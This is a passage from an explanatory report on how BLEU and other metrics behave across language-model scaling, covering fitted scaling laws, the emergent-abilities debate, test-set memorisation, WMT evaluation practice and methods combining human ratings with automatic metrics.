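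$$\left[1 - e^{-A (C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right] \times \left[1 - e^{-B (n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

C is the computation, n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A third factor reduces the predicted score to nearly zero if the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Unlike the law from Isik and colleagues, this one can't predict a BLEU score above 1, or 100 on the usual scale.

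The team fitted the formula to 12 versions of Meta's Llama 2, six with 7 billion parameters and six with 13 billion. The models translated 250 sentences from each of five languages into English, with up to 511 example translations in the prompt. The average error was only 0.7 BLEU points. But the larger models had used only about twice as much computation as the smaller ones, so the real test came from five models outside the fit:

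| Model | Computation, relative to Llama 2 13B | Actual BLEU minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 | +5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.25 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.4 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 | −5.4 |

Montgomery and colleagues describe this as good generalisation, which seems generous for BLEU. According to their own constants, going from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one raises BLEU by about 2 points, from 14 to 16, so an error of 5 or 6 points is larger than the effect of nearly doubling the computation. The forecast was too low for one of the two smallest models and too high for the other, although both used similar amounts of computation. Something besides computation evidently affects how well a model translates, and the developers' choice of training text is an obvious candidate. The 70-billion Llama, which is from the same family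 as the fitted models, had a smaller error than three of the four models from other families.

The four formulas for BLEU behave quite differently when someone extends them without limit:

| Source | BLEU depends on | Highest BLEU the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Loss, with no floor | The fitted constant C |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Loss, with a floor | The BLEU score at the floor |
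| Isik and colleagues | Pretraining data | None |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Computation and prompt length | 100 |

Even a ceiling of 100 is too high to be informative, because good translations rarely come near it. Only the floor in the second formula gives a realistic limit, but that formula failed on source-original text.

Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, predicted BLEU without choosing a formula for the curve. They used *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that predicts a curve from related curves and gives a margin of error for each point. They finetuned M2M100, a multilingual translation model, at 175 million, 615 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and plotted BLEU against the amount of finetuning data. They then forecast the last nine points of the largest model's curve from its first few points and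 the complete curves of the two smaller models.

The forecasts had a lower average error than those from standard formulas, but they varied more between repeated runs. In a second experiment, the method predicted entire curves for language pairs with no scores, using data from pairs that shared a source or target language. Its predictions were more uncertain for BLEU than for chrF, but the two metrics have different scales, so the comparison is only rough. Schram and colleagues used at most 30 curves per dataset, which is realistic for a team with a limited budget but leaves the method's accuracy on much larger models unknown.

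Most scaling laws count training data without regard to its quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term Q to a standard law for loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E$$

The English–German models had 133 million parameters and were trained on 500,000 to 2 million sentence pairs, up to half of which were damaged by blanking out half their tokens. Q is the share of undamaged pairs. One of the two fits gave β = 0.25 and γ = 0.17, which implies that damaging half the pairs was about as harmful as discarding 38% of the data, so the models still learned something from the damaged pairs. The law predicts only loss, so forecasting BLEU from it would also require a relation between loss and BLEU, with all the problems described above.

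Forecasts of other abilities have similar problems. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from pretraining loss. Scores closely followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the past scores and token-by-token losses of many public models. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

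## Does BLEU make abilities seem to appear suddenly?

BLEU can make steady progress look more sudden than it is, but much less than a test that gives credit only for perfect answers. The question comes from a dispute about *emergent abilities*, skills that small language models lack and large ones have. Some researchers think models really acquire these skills abruptly as they grow, while others think many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

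### The evidence for sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) looked for tasks on which scores stay close to random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of such a curve would not predict the rise. Much of their evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On a test of adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion.

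One emergent task, scored with BLEU, was converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to zero on it. Translation itself is a less clear case. Wei and colleagues classed a BIG-bench task on translating a constructed language as one that improved smoothly, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives few-shot translation as an example of emergence.

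Wei and colleagues also compared task scores with cross-entropy loss on six emergent tasks. Among the small models, the loss kept improving while exact match, BLEU and accuracy stayed near chance, so these models were getting better in a way the scores didn't reflect. But on the phonetic task, the loss curve also bent at the model size where BLEU rose sharply, so the use of BLEU doesn't explain the whole jump.

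In another check, the team rescored three tasks with every metric BIG-bench provided, including BLEU, BLEURT and ROUGE, a word-overlap score designed for summaries. The jumps appeared under all of them, and the team concluded that exact match couldn't fully explain emergence.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the assumption that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

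$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The chance of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$. If an answer has K tokens and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, then

$$\text{chance of a perfect answer} \approx p^K, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx K(1-p)$$

The table shows both quantities for ten-token answers from an invented family of models, in which each tenfold increase in size halves the loss:

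| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 36.8% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but perfect answers seem to appear suddenly in the last two rows. A small test set makes the change look even more sudden. The second model answers about one question in 3,000 perfectly, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

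Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers with four or five digits jumped at the largest sizes. They then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Performance improved smoothly under this metric. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. The evidence is suggestive, but the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next one, so the experiment shows little about the shape of the curve between them.

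They then examined all of BIG-bench and found that at most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of a jump on any task. Among the emergent tasks Wei had listed by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, the jumps occurred under only four metrics. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases, and both give either full credit or none. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause.

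BLEU is one of the 39 metrics and probably one of the four, because Wei's list includes the phonetic task. Even so, it would account for less than 8% of the listed jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless class BLEU as a "sharp" metric. They point out that the text "hello there general" scores 0 against an identical reference, because three words contain no 4-gram. This flaw affects models of every size alike, so it can't explain a jump in scores between them. Their simulations are more relevant, because BLEU fell steeply in them when the share of wrong tokens rose from 5% to 10%.

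### Between single tokens and perfect answers

The toy model of BLEU gives a rough idea of how sharp the metric is. If each token matches the reference with probability p, BLEU is about p^2.5, while the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is p^10:

| Share of tokens right (p) | BLEU | Perfect ten-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 10.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 27.9 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 57.2 | 10.7% |

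BLEU rises from the first step, whereas exact match barely moves until p passes 0.6. In this model, BLEU rises with p as sharply as exact match would on answers 2.5 tokens long, whatever the sentence length. Exact match gets sharper as sentences get longer, and at p = 0.8 only about one 30-token sentence in 800 would be perfect.

In the invented family of models above, BLEU would be 1.8, 13.5, 36.8, 60.7 and 77.9. Exact match reaches 1.8, 13.5 and 36.8 only in models 100 times larger than those with the same BLEU scores. Plotting BLEU would therefore show steady growth, but a team that plotted exact match for the same models might report an emergent ability.

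*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) compared exact match and BLEU on real outputs from the CodeGen family of models, which translated programs from one programming language to another. Exact match was 0 at every model size. BLEU was above zero but stayed below 20, with no jump and no clear improvement as the models grew. The nonzero BLEU scores may not reflect skill, because programs share so many brackets and keywords that even a useless translation would match some n-grams.

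### What happens near zero

BLEU has a *floor effect*, meaning that large differences between models barely change the score when almost no 4-grams match. In the toy model, raising the share of correct tokens from 5% to 20% lifts BLEU only from 0.06 to 1.8. On a graph that runs up to 40, the line between those two scores would look flat.

The size of the test set determines whether such a model scores exactly zero. At p = 0.1, only one 4-gram in 10,000 matches. A hundred sentences of 20 tokens contain 1,700 4-grams, so there is about an 84% chance that none match and unsmoothed BLEU is 0. Three thousand such sentences contain 51,000 4-grams, of which about five would match, giving a BLEU of about 0.3. Smoothing the zero on the small test set gives about 0.4. All these scores look the same on an ordinary graph, so neither a larger test set nor smoothing removes the flat stretch. Both matter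 more on a logarithmic scale, which cannot show zero.

The effect is much larger for single sentences. Suppose a 20-token output has 10 matching words, four matching 2-grams, one matching 3-gram and no matching 4-gram. Correcting the word after the 3-gram adds one match of each length. This raises BLEU from 0 to 17.5 without smoothing, and from 11.5 to 17.5 with SacreBLEU's default smoothing. A study that averages unsmoothed sentence scores could therefore show a much sharper rise than one that reports corpus BLEU.

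A model that is able to translate can also score near zero because it isn't doing the task. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that, with one style of prompt, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters scored 1.96 BLEU from English to Hindi when given no example translation, and 13.95 when given one. The developers found two main problems, both worst without examples: the model kept writing after finishing the translation, or it wrote in the wrong language.

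The same thing can happen between models of different sizes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes research by Lu and others, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of *in-context learning* (using examples in the prompt), memory and knowledge of language. On this account, a larger model may score higher because it uses the examples better, without gaining a separate skill.

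### Do people want partial credit?

Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denied that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, Wei argued, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also argued that a smooth metric is most valuable if it can predict when the important metric will jump, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

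The argument is weaker for translation, because a translation with one clumsy word is often still useful. But some readers need a minimum level of accuracy. Suppose someone can use a translated contract only if none of its ten clauses contains a serious error. If each clause has an 80% chance of meeting that standard, 11% of contracts are usable. At 95%, 60% are. The share of usable contracts would then rise much faster than clause quality, and BLEU could miss the change. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study that measured whether people judge translations in this all-or-nothing way.

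### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that every jump is an illusion, and other researchers have found some that persist under continuous metrics. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made this point to Quanta Magazine (2024). *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that the language model BERT learned rules of grammar abruptly during training. The change was still clear when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that BERT gave to the grammatical sentence in each pair of sentences.

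In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the turning point remained when the team measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

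A second continuous metric, the *Brier score*, gave a less clear result. This score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, had already begun to improve before the turning point. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. For example, a model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although neither model's probabilities contain any information about the answer. This also weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that LaMDA's jumps disappear when measured with the Brier score.

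None of Du and colleagues' tests involved translation. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) did study translation in *Copy First, Translate Later*, but they measured accuracy on single words instead of BLEU. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. Average accuracy rose gradually to 32.1%. At first, however, the model succeeded mainly by copying word pieces that the two languages share. It didn't correctly translate any word that shared no pieces with its translation until it had trained on about 11 billion tokens. A smooth average can therefore hide the start of a separate skill, which is the opposite of the problem Schaeffer and colleagues described.

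### Chance, and forecasts of sudden change

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, with models of the same size differing only in their random starting point, then asked them to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, successes and failures. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a success followed a failure. The two groups remained when the team measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring hadn't created them.

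They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset part of the model at random 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. All the runs of a model three times as large succeeded. A translation model that either recognises the task or continues in the wrong language might behave the same way, but the team didn't test this.

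Some recent work suggests that a sudden change can still be predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for an internal sign that precedes a skill during training. Across 80 runs, the sign typically appeared 84% of the way to the point where the skill emerged, so it can be used to estimate when the skill will emerge. The method works only for small models and for skills whose internal signs are already known. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, PassUntil (2024), which can measure even tiny chances of success. Researchers can use it to predict from small models how likely a larger one is to solve a given problem, which is the kind of evidence Wei had found missing.

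### Checking a jump in BLEU

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump remains when researchers change the metric, test data and prompt, and if they can identify a mechanism behind it. These checks can be applied to GPT-3's Romanian–English BLEU score, which, with 64 examples in the prompt, rose from 1.3 at 125 million parameters to 20.7 at 350 million.

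BLEU's sharpness doesn't seem to explain that rise. When the toy model is used to convert the scores back, the share of correct tokens is about 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger. The conversion is crude, especially at low scores, but this gain is still much larger than the next one, to 0.61 at 1.3 billion parameters.

However, the jump disappears when the prompt contains no examples. The same two models then scored 2.1 and 2.7. The larger model may be better at using examples, which is the in-context explanation, or it may have had a luckier training run. Testing the second possibility would require several models of each size, but OpenAI reported only one of each.

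## What does BLEU miss as language models improve?

A BLEU curve can bend because the models' translation ability changes or because the error in BLEU changes. Suppose people would give a model with N parameters an average rating of Q(N) out of 100, and its BLEU score is

$$\text{BLEU}(N) = a + b\,Q(N) + e(N)$$

The constants a and b convert one scale to the other, and e(N) is the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. If e is the same for every model, it moves the whole curve up or down without altering its shape. If e depends on N, the curve can bend even where quality rises steadily. In this invented family, the larger models translate better, but their wording is also further from the reference:

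| Relative size | Human rating | BLEU with a constant error | Shift in the error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 78 | 34.0 | −0.5 | 33.5 |
| 100 | 84 | 37.0 | −2.0 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 39.0 | −4.5 | 34.5 |

Measured by BLEU, progress stops at the third model. Even a small shift in the score matters, because the real gains between large models can be small. With 64 examples in the prompt, GPT-3's Romanian–English BLEU score rose by only 2.5 points from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter one.

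### Less literal translations

BLEU understates progress if larger models translate more freely than small ones. In *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023) compared GPT models with conventional neural translation systems. They matched words between each source sentence and its translation, then measured how many source words had no counterpart and how much the word order changed. When translating from English, the GPT models were less literal but scored about as well or better on quality metrics. Human judges also found their translations less literal, and the difference was greatest for sentences containing idioms.

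That study compared two kinds of system, so it doesn't show that models of one kind translate less literally as they grow. Researchers could test this by applying the same two measures to the models in a scaling study, which requires no human ratings. If larger models do translate less literally, BLEU's error probably changes with size too. Freitag and colleagues found with post-editing that the effect can be large enough to make BLEU fall when people see an improvement.

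A low BLEU score for a general language model can also reflect real weaknesses in its translations. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, learned to translate without being trained specifically for it. In *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022) chose better examples for its prompts, tested it on more recent texts and had experts rate the output. PaLM still lagged behind the best systems trained on sentences paired with their translations. The expert ratings confirmed that PaLM was worse, but because they use a different scale from BLEU, they can't show how much of a BLEU gap comes from style.

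### Translations in the training data

BLEU overstates progress if larger models remember more of the test set. A model that has seen a reference during training may reproduce it word for word, which no ordinary translator would do. Suppose that each token matches with probability 0.6, as in the toy model of BLEU, except in sentences whose references the model has memorised. If all sentences are equally long, the precisions are approximately:

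| References memorised | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.130 | 27.9 |
| 5% | 0.620 | 0.392 | 0.255 | 0.173 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 0.640 | 0.424 | 0.294 | 0.217 | 36.3 |

Memorising one reference sentence in twenty adds 4.3 BLEU points, mainly because it raises 4-gram precision by a third. If a small model has memorised none of the references and a large one has memorised 10%, the large model scores 8.4 points higher even though both translate new text equally well.

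A model can learn a real skill from other translations in its training data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found more than 30 million pairs of translated texts in PaLM's training data, across at least 44 languages. They then trained small models with and without such pairs. Removing the pairs made translation substantially worse, but the effect was smaller in larger models.

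When translated text in the training data raises BLEU scores, the scores don't overstate ability, since the models really do translate better. But a study that attributes the whole improvement to model size may be wrong, because the amount of translated text also matters, though less for larger models. Two series of models trained on different web text could then have BLEU curves with different slopes.

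### When the output isn't just a translation

A prompt can change BLEU without changing how well a model translates. Some models begin their answer with a phrase such as "Here is the translation:", which counts as five tokens. Suppose a model's translations are 25 tokens long, match the references in length and score 30. If the model adds this phrase to every translation, and none of the added n-grams match, the score falls to 24.7. A larger model that translates equally well but leaves out the phrase would score 5.3 points higher.

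Output in the wrong language also lowers BLEU. If a tenth of the outputs are in another language and match nothing, every n-gram precision falls by a tenth, and so does BLEU, for example from 30 to 27. A user would be right to count these outputs as failures, but the model may be failing to follow the request rather than unable to translate, since it might translate correctly with an example in the prompt.

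If larger models make fewer such mistakes, BLEU overstates how much their translation skill has improved. It understates the improvement if a larger model has learned to add explanations or alternative translations that a smaller one omits. Researchers can check by reading a sample of outputs, removing commentary by a fixed rule, and separately reporting the share of outputs in the wrong language. They should apply the same rule to every model and publish the scores from before and after the removal.

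BLEU also gives little credit for following instructions about the translation. WMT (2026) attached instructions on matters such as formality, terminology and file format to the texts for its 2026 contest, and announced that ignoring them would count as a translation error. Using the informal German "du" where the instructions ask for "Sie" may stop only a few n-grams from matching the reference, but it can make a business letter unusable.

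Format errors can be common. Kanojia and colleagues checked the candidates for their machine-made references on 1,191 documents with HTML or JSON markup and found that only 62.6% kept the required number of paragraphs or elements. A better model may format far more of these documents correctly, but BLEU would understate that improvement if the words around the markup stayed the same.

### Test sets that are too easy

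If small models already translate most of a test set well, larger ones have little left to improve. *Hy-MT3* allows a comparison between FLORES-200, an older multilingual test set, and the texts from WMT's 2026 contest. The table gives scores out of 100 from TransRubric, Tencent's LLM judge, for its three translation models. *Hy-MT3* doesn't report BLEU here, but the effect of an easy test is visible:

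| Parameters | FLORES-200, English paired with other languages | WMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 88.2 | 70.6 |
| 7 billion | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| 30 billion | 94.8 | 85.6 |

Increasing model size from 7 to 30 billion parameters adds 1.2 points on FLORES-200 and 3.9 on the WMT texts. Scores from a second LLM judge, GEMBA, also rise more on the WMT texts, but the difference is smaller (1.3 points on WMT against 0.7 on FLORES-200). The two tests cover different languages, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

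BLEU saturates at a lower level of translation quality than an LLM judge does. Once a model has corrected its serious errors, its translations differ from the reference mostly in wording. BLEU then understates further progress, because replacing an adequate phrase with a better one raises the score only if the reference contains the better phrase.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues tried to make the test for WMT's 2025 contest harder (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). They used a neural model to predict, from the source text alone, how well systems would translate news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. They kept the texts with the lowest predicted translation quality, then removed garbled ones by hand. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, because these tend to use more complex language than reports of events.

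Professional raters then evaluated 60 systems, though not every system translated every language pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Only three years earlier, PaLM had trailed specialised systems. The human reference was in the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. The ratings couldn't reliably separate the members of that group.

A harder source text therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives models more errors to correct, but BLEU still penalises models for differing from a reference that people may like less than the models' translations.

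A test set can also be difficult for reasons other than translation. Speech was the hardest category in 2025, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that errors in the automatic transcripts were the cause. For Czech speech, the human translators worked from transcripts that had been corrected against the videos, while the systems received the uncorrected transcripts and the audio. A model that uses the audio may match the reference more closely than one that uses only the transcript, so some of its BLEU gain would come from better speech recognition.

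Even on these texts, the best translations scored near the top of the ESA scale. Kanojia and colleagues took the highest-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 contest. These translations averaged 94.2 out of 100, and the average reached 98.7 for Czech–German and 98.9 for English–Chinese. Choosing the highest of many noisy ratings inflates these figures, and no single system produced all the selected translations. Still, the scale ends at 100, so it can't show much improvement on a translation that already scores 98.

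### References that start as machine output

For 2026, WMT encouraged translators to correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch. BLEU scores computed against the corrected versions may overstate the quality of systems whose wording resembles the original machine translations, and scores might rise from one year's test set to the next even if translation quality doesn't improve.

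The corrected versions may also be better translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic evaluator that ranked post-edited human translations first or second in every language pair where they appeared. It gave translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3. An automatic evaluator may give higher scores to wording that resembles machine output, so its ranking can't establish which kind of reference is better. The paper says human judgments are needed to interpret the result.

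When a system's output resembles the references, a string-based metric can give that system a misleading score even if it ranks the others well. This happened with chrF and GPT-5.5, which had written some of the machine-made references.

### Adding a second metric

A second metric helps if its error changes with model size differently from BLEU's. chrF helps little when translations become less literal, because it also matches their text against the reference. COMET can give a paraphrase a high score, but a poor reference can still distort its scores. A reference-free metric avoids this problem, but it may give a high score to fluent text in the wrong language.

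If BLEU levels off while COMET keeps rising, the larger models may be paraphrasing more, or COMET may be giving higher scores to a style that people don't prefer. If both scores fall, as in some of Isik and colleagues' French experiments, translation quality is more likely to have declined. In either case, the researchers know which models' outputs to read first.

The second metric must also not have been used to build the models. In WMT's 2025 contest, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower than the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues cite this as evidence that automatic scores are biased.

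Some metrics also become less informative as translations improve. Kanojia and colleagues tested three learned metrics without references on the highest-rated translations from 2025 and correlated their scores with the ESA scores:

| Metric | Correlation on the best translations | Kendall's τ for ranking systems |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| xCOMET | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| CometKiwi | 0.07 | 0.17 |

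Correlations are usually lower when all the translations are good, as they are at the top of a scaling curve. CometKiwi was almost useless there. MetricX-24 was clearly the best of the three, but even its τ means it ordered only about 65% of system pairs correctly.

### Using newer texts

Testing on new texts is the simplest protection against memorised references. For their 2025 test, Kocmi and colleagues used news from February, social media posts from March and April, and an English story published online in April. Professional translators then wrote the references. A model whose training data ended before those dates couldn't have seen these English texts or their translations.

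The protection doesn't last, because WMT publishes its test sets and later models may train on them. It also varied between texts: the two Japanese stories in the 2025 test had only recently appeared in an online archive, but their author had published them in 1938 and 1942. A scaling study needs source texts newer than the training data of its most recent model, and it has to rerun every model on them, including the oldest.

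Comparing BLEU scores on an old test set and a new one can reveal memorisation. Suppose a small model scores 25 on the old set and 22 on the new one, while a large model scores 35 and 28. The large model's lead falls from 10 points to 6, as it would if it had memorised part of the old set. However, the new texts may be harder in a way that affects the large model more. A laboratory with access to its training data can check more directly by searching that data for the reference sentences and recalculating BLEU without those it finds.

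### Rating a few model sizes by hand

Human ratings can show whether BLEU's error changes along a scaling curve, and a study doesn't need them for every model. If four models translate the same 200 segments, rating all 800 translations takes about 12 hours at 53.7 seconds each, the average in the trial of contrastive ESA. Researchers could choose the smallest model, the largest, and one on each side of a bend in the BLEU curve. If BLEU flattens between those last two while the ratings keep rising, the bend probably comes from the metric rather than from a slowdown in translation quality.

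Human ratings must be careful enough to distinguish between good translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* re-examined eight systems that WMT's ESA ratings had separated into only two levels of quality, with seven systems in the same level. New ESA ratings collected for the paper separated them into six levels, and the paper's own protocol, RATE, separated them into seven. In another comparison of eight systems, WMT's ratings gave four levels, the new ESA ratings five and RATE eight.

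Since the new ESA ratings also showed more differences than WMT's, the improvement can't come only from the new protocol. The choice of raters and the way they work may matter as much. A flat line of human ratings could therefore mean that the raters missed real differences between the larger models. WMT responded to this kind of problem in 2026 with side-by-side rating. It also planned to have people rate nearly all the systems, without first eliminating some based on automatic scores, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

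### Combining human ratings with a metric

Researchers don't have to choose between a few human ratings and many metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe *prediction-powered evaluation*, which uses both to estimate how much better people would rate one model than another:

1. Both models translate the same set of source segments.
2. People rate both translations of a small random sample. The difference between the two ratings of a segment is d.
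3. A metric scores both translations of every segment. The difference between its two scores is f.
4. The researchers correct the average human difference for any sign that the sample was unusual.

The estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the rated or unrated segments, and λ sets the metric's weight. In an invented example, people score the larger model 4.0 points higher on the rated segments. Its lead on the metric is 6.0 points on those segments but only 5.0 on the unrated ones, so the rated sample seems to contain too many segments that suit the larger model. With λ = 0.5, the estimated lead falls from 4.0 to 3.5 points.

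If the metric overrates the larger model, it should do so by the same amount on average in both sets when the sample is random, so the subtraction removes this bias. This is useful for a scaling curve because the estimate is still right on average even if the bias differs at every model size.

The value of λ that gives the most precise estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d, f)}{(1 + L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

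L is the number of rated segments and U the number of unrated ones. If the metric's differences have no relation to people's, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human ratings. If there are many unrated segments, the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between d and f. A correlation of 0.4 would reduce it by 16%.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from WMT's 2022 to 2024 contests. People had rated every segment in them, so the true difference between each pair of systems was known. In each trial, the researchers kept the human ratings of 20 to 200 segments and hid those of 800 others. With GEMBA alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with the human ratings brought that share close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than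 with human ratings alone.

They also calculated how much human rating each metric would save, on average over all pairs of systems:

| Dataset | BLEU | chrF | COMET | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 18.6% |
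| Japanese–English, 2023 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 4.3% | 7.9% | 11.2% | 12.4% |

BLEU saves almost nothing. Its 0.3% saving for English–Chinese may partly reflect poor tokenisation of Chinese, since spBLEU saved 3.9% on the same data, but BLEU did little better elsewhere. It can still rank whole systems well, as on the Japanese–English data, where its system-level correlation with human ratings was 0.94. The saving is small because it depends on predicting which of two translations of the same segment people prefer, and by how much, which BLEU does poorly.

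Even the best metrics save less than a fifth of the rating work, so most of the information still comes from human ratings. If the differences between two models' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across segments, the margin of error with 200 rated segments is 2.77 points. BLEU's highest saving in the table would reduce that to 2.71 points, and the highest saving by any metric would reduce it to 2.50.

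These savings may differ in a scaling study. Gao and colleagues compared systems from WMT's contests, but BLEU is more reliable for closely related models, so BLEU might save more within one model family. Their method also assumes that a system's score is the average of its segment scores. This isn't true of corpus BLEU, so a study would have to use smoothed sentence-level BLEU instead.

In a small study, people should rate every model on the same source segments. Using different segments for each model increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. The choice of significance test also matters when the sample is small. With 20 rated segments, the standard test gave false positives in up to 12.3% of simulated trials, instead of the intended 5%. The rate for a *permutation test*, which is similar to the approximate randomisation in SacreBLEU,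 stayed close to 5%.
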